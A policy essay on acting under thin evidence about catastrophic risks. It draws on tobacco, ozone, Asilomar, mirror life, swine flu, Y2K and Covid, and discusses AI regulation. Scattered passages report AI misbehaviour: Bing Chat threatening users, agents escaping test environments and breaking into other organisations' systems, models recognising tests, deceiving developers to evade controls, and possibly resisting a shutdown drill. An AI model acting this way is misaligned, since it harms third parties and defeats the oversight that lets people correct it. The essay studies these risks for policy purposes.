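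A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a safeguard costs £2 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage if a certain danger is real, and officials think there is a 20% chance that it is. Building the safeguard now is worth 0.2 × 20 − 2 = £2 billion on average. Alternatively, officials could wait a year for a study that will settle the question, and build the safeguard only if the danger is real. If q is the chance that a real danger strikes during that year, waiting is worth

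0.2 × (1 − q) × (20 − 2) = 3.6 × (1 − q) billion pounds

Waiting is better if q is below 44%, because officials will probably find that they don't need the safeguard. But if officials would learn nothing from the study after a year, waiting only leaves the country unprotected for longer, and they should build the safeguard now. The case for waiting depends on how quickly better evidence will arrive, which governments can influence.

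### The case for a high standard

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Also in 2024, 17 AI researchers argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting highly committal policies.

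Some of these critics want regulators to look at marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what existing technology allows. If a chatbot explains how to grow a bacterium, but any search engine finds the same instructions, restricting the chatbot protects nobody. A regulator who tests only the chatbot will miss this.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, is stricter. It criticises scenarios such as *AI 2027* for persuading readers through the logic of a story. It also cautions against trusting forecasting models that experts haven't widely accepted. For example, when a city council debates a railway, supporters and opponents can each produce a spreadsheet that supports their case, and few voters can find the hidden assumptions. The post also criticises the use of evidence that doesn't match the claim, such as treating progress in coding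 as proof that AI will soon do everything else.

But the post supports some preparation without proof. It endorses the Finnish policy of *huoltovarmuus*, under which the state ensures that vital services can continue in an unexpected crisis, and would include hypothetical AI threats in that work because the extra cost is low. It would require much stronger evidence only for drastic measures aimed specifically at AI. A standard that rises with the cost of the measure is easier to defend than a fixed one.

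One reader replied that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and may be no better supported by evidence. The post's answer was that money not spent on AI can go to causes with proven benefits, such as global health. That is a good argument about a charity's budget, but it is less relevant to a government deciding whether to require a safety test, which may cost the taxpayer little. Another of the post's standards is that good studies should withstand replication. Researchers can repeat tests of today's models, but they can't apply that standard to a catastrophe that has never happened.

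### Tobacco, fossil fuels and ozone

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that a very high standard draws attention to risks that are easy to study and benefits companies that control the data. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers could learn little from it. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight.

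They also warn that industries have demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign of delay, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

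Casper and colleagues see a similar conflict of interest in AI. They report that five of the 17 researchers who asked for a high standard of evidence had company affiliations that the article didn't list. The article later disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name the companies. As with Alibek's company, the conflict is a reason to check the argument rather than dismiss it.

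Tobacco is a limited precedent for deciding how much evidence to require about a catastrophic loss of control of AI. By 1965 researchers had studied thousands of people with lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes the disease in men. Scientists had also measured the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1958 and understood how the gas traps heat. In both cases, opponents of regulation disputed evidence that already existed. For a catastrophic loss of control of AI, there are no victims to count and no comparable measurements. The tobacco case shows that people with something to lose can keep raising the standard of proof, but not how low the standard should be when evidence is thin.

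Damage to the ozone layer is a closer match. In 1974 two chemists correctly predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States acted on the prediction in 1978 by banning most sprays that contained these gases, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. However, other scientists could test the chemistry in a laboratory, and manufacturers could replace the gases in most spray cans fairly cheaply. Nobody has as reliable a theory of advanced AI, and there is no cheap substitute for the most capable models.

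Another problem is that Casper and colleagues' examples (tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and global warming) were all real dangers, so they make delay look foolish. To find out how often governments are right to act on thin evidence, researchers would also have to include false alarms, where acting early would have looked like a mistake.

### Laws that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a bad reason to postpone a labeling requirement, because labels provide information that people lack.

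One source lists 15 process rules for AI, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and documenting how to shut a model down. By its count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine, and the UK and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute for AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also calls for developer reporting that generates evidence.

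Many people who want a high standard of evidence agree with those who would accept a lower one that governments should encourage tests before an AI model's release, monitor its effects afterwards and protect outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith. The two camps mainly disagree about bans and other burdensome restrictions.

California's policy followed this distinction. A year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly requires transparency. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and send summaries to the state about the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, document their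 safety tests and report serious incidents (KultureGeek, *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*).

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger | 72 hours | "without undue delay" |
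| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with yearly sales of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The American fines are so much smaller that a large developer could treat them as a minor expense, although a public violation might damage its reputation.

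The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls also counts if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers without hurting anybody, the developer might not have to report it. Officials could learn a lot from such a near miss, so a law meant to provide early warning should require reports before anyone is hurt.

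Casper and colleagues think these rules impose a light burden, partly because the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. They also argue that process rules would lead to stricter ones, as some fear, only if the resulting information persuaded legislators that stricter rules were necessary, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

The rules also counteract an incentive to stay ignorant. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down possible dangers, since a written warning can help the other side in court. A legal duty to document risks makes silence riskier for the company than an honest report. But the reports depend on reliable tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a developer could send the government an honest report that is wrong.

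### Promises that depend on a threshold

Some evidence about the dangers of AI will arrive only when AI has become more dangerous. Governments and companies can prepare by making if-then commitments, which are agreements to take a measure only if a particular danger appears. One university health system made such a commitment for smallpox vaccination. Because the measure depends on the danger and not on a date, someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can agree to the same commitment.

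A typical commitment starts with a capability, such as helping a person without scientific training to make a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model for it. If the model exceeds a set threshold, the developer must add specified safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of users. Under Meta's framework, the company must not release a model if its risk is high, and must stop developing it if the risk is critical.

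An alarm for dangerous AI capabilities, like the trigger for replacing a dike, must leave time to act. If a company tests its models every six months and needs another three to build safeguards, it should set the alarm at least nine months of progress below the level that requires those safeguards. This margin is hard to set when capabilities appear suddenly. Bengio and colleagues found that companies leave different margins.

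Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and the promises had some effect. Several developers added safeguards before releasing new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Once a model came close enough to the threshold, they treated the lack of proof that it was safe as sufficient reason to act.

The main weakness is verification, because the developer normally chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to check a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before the developer releases a model. Mengesha and colleagues add that thresholds differ substantially between companies, and that disagreement about whether a model has crossed one can block action. They want governments to verify and enforce these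 commitments because competition tends to undermine voluntary restraint.

A company can easily change its own safety promises, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did in February 2026. Under earlier versions of its policy, it would not train or release models beyond a threshold until it had suitable safeguards, even if this meant pausing. The new version dropped that general promise. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes a delay depend partly on whether the company is ahead of its rivals. Anthropic also promised regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

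Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would take the lead. That may be true, but the company already had competitors when it made the original promise. The reports may give governments more evidence, but they don't replace a commitment to stop, because a company can publish an accurate account of a danger and continue anyway.

### Stopping before the danger exists

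Scientists have sometimes halted research before anyone had shown it was harmful. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and other leading scientists asked laboratories worldwide to suspend certain kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

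About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how research on recombinant DNA should proceed. They had almost no data on the danger, so they matched precautions to their best guess of the risk. Researchers could do low-risk experiments with ordinary laboratory hygiene. For riskier ones they needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and they agreed not to do the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them from the late 1970s as experiments proved safer than people had feared.

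Nobody has linked an epidemic to this research, but that doesn't show whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. Either way, they disrupted the work fairly little, because the broad halt lasted only about seven months and scientists revised the rules as they learned more. Critics object that the scientists were judging their own field and left biological weapons off the agenda.

Mirror life is a more recent case, and the feared organism doesn't exist yet. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not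 infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

The group included researchers who had worked towards making mirror cells. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try to build one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to make one. Little would be lost by this, because the hoped-for benefits, such as longer-lasting drugs, mostly come from single mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living cell.

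So far the response has come mainly from scientists and advisory bodies. Researchers discussed possible limits at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror organisms. They still disagree about where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help chemists produce drugs but would also be a step toward making a mirror bacterium.

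A halt is easier to justify for mirror life than for advanced AI, even under a cautious rule such as maximin. Everyone can agree on what a mirror bacterium is, few laboratories could build one, and no company depends on selling them. AI developers already have customers and investors, and people disagree about what superintelligence means, which also complicates the proposed American ban on it. Asilomar's scientists could resume most of their work within months, but a pause on AI might last for years if nobody could say what evidence would end it.

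### The NSA and the cryptography findings

In 2026 governments had to respond to early signs of danger from AI, including signs that it could weaken encryption. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that an Anthropic model had helped researchers find better attacks on two cryptographic methods. One was a proposed standard for digital signatures and the other was a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher, so no systems in use were at risk.

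Later findings worried officials more. *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, a Turkish account of an Axios report, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption systems in use, but thought they might be close to doing so with enough computing power. The NSA reportedly asked them to pause the research. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that only small teams working closely with the agency should continue. It also quotes a senior British cybersecurity official confirming a new and valid discovery.

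On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said publicly that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but advised businesses to move quickly too.

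Adopting the new encryption required less evidence than the pause. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that President Trump had already ordered a faster transition in June. The government would need the new encryption to protect against quantum computers even if AI never broke anything. Delay is also risky because spies can copy encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption. A pause, by contrast, is useful only if other countries don't make the same discoveries in the meantime.

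In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI used that argument to oppose slowing legitimate research. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027. They did not announce a pause, and AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took the statement to mean that the companies' tests were continuing. Both companies have a commercial interest in continuing, but they are probably right that they can't keep a mathematical weakness secret for long.

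The government could ask experts to check the mathematics, so its evidence of a weakness was much firmer than any forecast of AI takeover. The companies are sensibly keeping their methods secret, so the public can't check the mathematics and has to trust the NSA and the companies about how serious the danger is.

### The EU and the escaped agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, responded in October by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. The Commission received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

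The Commission plans formal investigations, which could begin in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. On 6 December, it was still studying the companies' replies and had not confirmed the plan, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The legal dispute is about when a model becomes dangerous enough for the law to apply. The act exempts research, and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could punish a company after an escape but could not require better containment beforehand. Bloomberg's sources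 suggest a broader reading, in which the escapes could show that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. That would give regulators a reason to inspect future tests before anything goes wrong.

The Commission had more evidence than governments usually have about a new threat, because the companies had admitted what happened. It still took about three months after OpenAI's disclosure in July to request more information. If it opens an investigation in January, that will be six months after the disclosure.

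## What happened when the feared event came or did not

A government that prepares for an unprecedented threat often has to defend its decision after nothing has happened. The absence of the event is weak evidence that preparing was a mistake. If officials prepare for a pandemic because they correctly estimate a 10% chance of one, it will still fail to arrive nine times out of ten. To judge the decision fairly, reviewers need to establish what officials knew when they made it and what would have happened without the preparations. The second is harder because nobody can observe it.

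### The pandemic of 1976

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, began falling ill with flu. Most had that winter's ordinary strain, but laboratories found swine flu in several, including a man who had died after an overnight hike. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the US health secretary, reconstructs what followed. Investigators confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus.

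Officials had good reasons to worry. The swine flu virus had passed from person to person, and few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity. It also resembled the strain then blamed for the pandemic of 1918, which had killed about 500,000 Americans. A weaker reason was the theory that flu pandemics come every 11 years, which was based on only two intervals, 1946 to 1957 and 1957 to 1968. But doctors searched the rest of New Jersey, other army camps and foreign countries, and found no other outbreak of swine flu spreading between people.

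The committee that advises the government on vaccines met on 10 March to discuss the outbreak. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none gave a number at the meeting. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, then called a pandemic a "strong possibility" in a memo. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official answered "unknown". But on 15 March Mathews told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". President Ford soon announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

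In his memo, Sencer demanded a decision within two weeks because vaccine manufacturers needed to order eggs, in which they grow the virus. The government had to decide that quickly whether to make the vaccine, but it could have waited months to decide whether to inject 213 million people. Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer should have separated the two decisions.

They also list assumptions that nobody had stated openly or examined, including that one dose would protect everybody, that the programme would need no new liability law, and that the states could finish vaccinating in three months. All three were wrong. Children didn't respond well to a single dose. The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them against claims for side effects, so Congress had to pass a law. Vaccination began only on 1 October. Sencer and Millar (2006) report in *Reflections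 on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that 45 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks. That was a record for a flu season, but at the same rate vaccinating the whole population would have taken 47 weeks.

The government suspended the programme on 16 December because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) counted 1,098 patients who fell ill with it between October and January, of whom 532 had recently been vaccinated and 543 had not. Only about a fifth of the population had been vaccinated, so the rate was roughly 1.2 per 100,000 among vaccinated people and 0.3 among the rest. The difference matches the study's estimate for adults of just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about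 400 cases in all. Swine flu never spread beyond Fort Dix, so the vaccinations had no benefit to offset these cases.

### The decision point the plan lacked

At the meeting on 10 March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make the government stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because the vaccine takes two weeks to work, long enough for flu to spread across a city and be carried elsewhere by plane. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who thought a pandemic very likely, still defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

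The break-even method from the smallpox example also works for the choice between vaccinating at once and waiting. At the rate later observed, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Let p be the chance of a pandemic and D the number of deaths that a late start would cause if one came. If a case of the syndrome counts as heavily as a death, which overstates its harm, immediate vaccination is better when

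p × D > (1 − p) × 2,000

D has to be above 8,000 if p is 20%, which even a moderate pandemic could reach, and above 98,000 if p is 2%, which would take a very severe one. Nobody knew about this side effect in March 1976, so officials couldn't have done this exact calculation. But the committee's private estimates covered the whole range, and discussing them would have shown that the case for vaccinating before a second outbreak was much weaker than the case for making the vaccine. Making the vaccine cost about $100 million, so at a 2% chance of a pandemic, it was worth doing if the vaccine would prevent $5 billion of harm when one came.

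In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their report, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Leading sceptics in the states told them they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if swine flu had reappeared. Without a trigger, Ford had no obvious moment to reconsider. He had announced the programme without conditions, and nothing had changed as long as his advisers told him a pandemic remained possible.

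Sencer and Millar, who ran the programme, argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They point out that the side effect would have seemed minor if the virus had spread. But they accept that the decision to begin vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix is "worthy of serious question and debate". Both sides' accounts support making the vaccine and differ mainly on whether to use it before anyone else fell ill.

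### The date that passed quietly

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, arose because programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory. A computer might read 00 as 1900 and miscalculate a person's age, reject a credit card or shut down a machine. The Canberra Times reports that Australia's Treasury noted that firms could plan ahead because they knew the date, and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence.

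*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates that the United States spent about $100 billion on repairs and preparations. Estimates for the world range from $300 billion to $500 billion. After midnight, people reported hundreds of faults, but none caused serious disruption. Either the repairs had worked or there had been little to repair. To tell which, we need to know what happened to computers that nobody repaired.

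In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) notes that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and that many small firms and schools did little to prepare, yet few of them had any trouble. He concludes that most organisations should have repaired in advance only the systems that could not be allowed to stop, and fixed other faults as they appeared.

The Senate committee admitted that the quiet abroad was surprising. It suggested that late starters had learned from the countries that went first, and had done more work in the last two months than outsiders realised. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, adds that automated tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of computer code to a few cents. Thomas led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, so he had a professional stake in its value, but he gives useful figures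 from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations. It used telephone lines as a rough substitute for the number of computers:

| Country | Spending in 1999 | Phone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

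Italy therefore made substantial preparations. But the table covers only 1999, when Italy was hurrying to catch up and the United States had already done much of its work. The company that supplied these figures put total American spending at $134 billion, or nearly $780 per line. If most of Italy's spending came in 1999, the real gap was much wider than two to one, and Italy still had no disaster. Quiggin also asks why Australia should not have copied Italy, if a country could start late and benefit from others' work. Waiting would have been sensible for one country, but if every country had waited, nobody would have developed the tools.

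Tests on unrepaired machines are better evidence than comparisons between countries, because they show directly what would have gone wrong. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks in one of its car factories to 31 December 1999, and the security system locked everybody in or out. A Swedish nuclear plant tried the same thing and its reactor shut down. The British military found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Some faults were missed, and more than 150 pregnant women in Britain received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening because a program miscalculated their ages.

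These examples show that the danger was real, but people remember and repeat the alarming ones. Complete counts suggest that serious faults were rare in ordinary equipment. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and that three of those, about 4%, would have gone wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of the chips built into machines to fail. By the last months of 1999, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

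The evidence supports repairing power stations, hospitals, banks and weapons in advance, but gives much less support to checking every device in every office. In surveys, more than 70% of American companies said they had Y2K faults before 2000, and the public had noticed almost none of them. This suggests that the problem was widespread and that most firms could fix faults after they appeared.

Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that Stephen Horn, who chaired a congressional inquiry into Y2K, argued that the money must have been well spent because private companies would not have wasted hundreds of millions of dollars. But Quiggin explains why companies might have wasted money. Managers who advised waiting would get little credit if nothing went wrong and might face blame and a lawsuit if something did, while those who spent too much could always say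 that the spending had worked.

Governments could have settled more of this by collecting counts like Kraft's early on, or by comparing similar offices that had and had not made repairs, but hardly anyone did so, even afterwards. Slate observed that the Senate report avoided examining in depth whether the money was well spent. Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years later in *Y2K* and found that few people had changed their minds.

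### Whether the best-prepared countries did better against Covid-19

Covid-19 tested preparations that governments had mostly made for other diseases. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their laboratories, disease surveillance, emergency plans and other capabilities. The United States came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9. Both then recorded more Covid-19 deaths per person than most other countries.

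The first studies were critical of the index. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that it did not predict how well the mostly rich members of the OECD responded to Covid-19. Aitken and colleagues (2020) reported in the title of their paper that it did predict the burden of the disease, "but in the opposite direction", meaning that countries with higher scores had heavier burdens.

Comparisons of recorded deaths have two serious flaws, though. High-scoring countries tend to have older populations, for whom Covid-19 was far more dangerous, and they also record deaths more completely. Suppose a fifth of the population catches the virus in each of two countries. In the older country, 1% of those infected die and doctors record every death, which gives 200 recorded deaths per 100,000 people. In the younger one, 0.2% die and doctors record a quarter of the deaths, which gives 10. The older country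 appears to have done 20 times worse, although the virus spread equally far in both.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) corrected for both problems in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*. They compared excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, with the number expected from each country's age structure. This reversed the earlier result, and countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. The United States remained an exception and did much worse than its score suggested.

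That doesn't show that the preparations saved the lives. High-scoring countries are mostly rich, and rich countries also got vaccines first. The result also depends on which outcome is measured. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators covered 177 countries and, after adjusting for differences such as age, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

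An index can record that a country has a plan and a laboratory, but not easily whether leaders will use them or whether the plan is for the right disease. The UK could therefore score high even though, as the Covid-19 Inquiry later found, it had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

### Smallpox vaccine against mpox

A stock bought for a threat that never arrives can still be useful against another. The older smallpox vaccine had side effects, so the American government paid for a safer one, now sold as Jynneos, and in 2007 signed a Project BioShield contract for 20 million doses. In 2022 mpox, a related and usually much milder disease, spread through many countries where it had been rare. Jynneos protects against both diseases, and American regulators had approved it for both in 2019.

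Biodefence spending was a partial success in the 2022 monkeypox outbreak. Most of the original vaccine doses had expired by then. The New York Times reported in *How the U.S. Let 20 Million Monkeypox Vaccine Doses Expire* (2022) that the stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses when the outbreak began, enough for 1,200 people. The government owned much more vaccine in bulk, but the manufacturer needed time to put it into vials. In August regulators allowed doctors to stretch the supply by injecting a fifth of the usual dose into the skin. Deputy and colleagues (2023) later estimated that two doses prevented about 66% of the cases for which people would have sought medical care.

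The stockpile also held more than 100 million doses of an older type of vaccine, which doctors hardly used. Its side effects would be acceptable in a smallpox epidemic that killed a third of its victims, but they were hard to justify for a disease that killed very few of the Americans who caught it. A large stock designed for the worst case can therefore be of little use in a milder emergency.

Small omissions from a stockpile can matter too. The UK's stock of protective equipment for pandemic flu was useful against Covid-19, but it contained no gowns. The National Audit Office (2020) reported that in June 2019, about half a year before the disease appeared, government advisers had recommended adding them.

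### Voters reward relief but not prevention

Politicians have an electoral reason to neglect stockpiles. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county-level results of American presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters between 1985 and 2004. The president's party tended to gain votes in a county when the county received more disaster relief, but made no detectable gain when the county received more money to prepare for disasters.

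Healy and Malhotra also compared preparedness spending with later damage, and estimated that each dollar spent prevented about $15 of future damage. Other research has found smaller savings. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimated in 2005 that federal grants saved $4 per dollar, and raised the figure to about $6 in a later study. Even at $4 per dollar, prevention would save much more than it costs, but voters did not reward it.

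The finding about votes has limits. Preparedness grants were much smaller than relief payments, so any electoral reward may have been too small to detect. Places that apply for such grants may also differ from places that don't.

Later research has mostly confirmed that voters reward disaster relief. Gasper and Reeves (2011), in *Make It Rain?*, found that American voters punished leaders for severe weather damage but rewarded presidents who granted disaster aid. Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011) estimated that the German government's generous aid after the 2002 Elbe flood raised its vote share in flooded areas by about seven percentage points, and that about a quarter of the gain lasted until the next election.

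Voters may fail to reward prevention even when they aren't short-sighted. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, use a mathematical model to show that reasonable voters may distrust spending on prevention because they can't tell whether it was needed or served special interests. Relief spending is easier to judge because voters can see the damage, such as flooded houses.

Floods recur, so a town that builds a flood wall may see it hold within a few years and can compare itself with a town that didn't build one. Nobody can make that comparison for a smallpox attack or the loss of control of an AI system. A president who prepares for one and sees nothing happen has spent money with no visible result, and may be remembered as Ford was for the 1976 swine flu vaccination program. Since nothing will probably happen even without preparation, a president can skip it and spend the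 money on something voters notice.

Y2K seems to contradict this, because governments and companies spent lavishly on prevention. They probably did so because everybody knew about the problem and its date, so anyone who ignored it could expect blame within months. Ford's officials felt similar pressure over swine flu. One of them warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Governments may therefore underspend on a threat while it is obscure and overspend once it is well known, even if its likelihood hasn't changed.

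### Threats that allow no second attempt

In all these cases, people could correct their mistakes. American officials stopped the swine flu programme when they found a side effect, engineers restarted computers that had misread the date, and governments changed their Covid-19 plans during the pandemic. Quiggin's advice to wait for faults and then fix them is reasonable for a payroll program, but it would not work for an AI system that people can't regain control of, because they would have no chance to fix it after the first serious failure.

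Reviews written afterwards would also be a biased sample. If a catastrophe left nobody able to hold an inquiry, every inquiry would concern a case in which it hadn't happened, so even a long series of reassuring reports would be weak evidence that the risk was low.

For such threats, a government has to look for mistakes beforehand. It can publish its assumptions and name the evidence that would change its course, as Neustadt and Fineberg wanted. It can also run a test like Chrysler's, which turned the clocks forward in 1997. For example, it could order a data centre to shut down and time how long that takes. This drill would test the order, the staff and the switches, but not how a capable AI system would behave if it were trying to prevent the shutdown. A system might also behave differently if it recognised the drill. Chrysler's test was more informative because its clocks could be expected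 to behave the same way in the test as on the real date, and the company still had more than two years to fix what it found.
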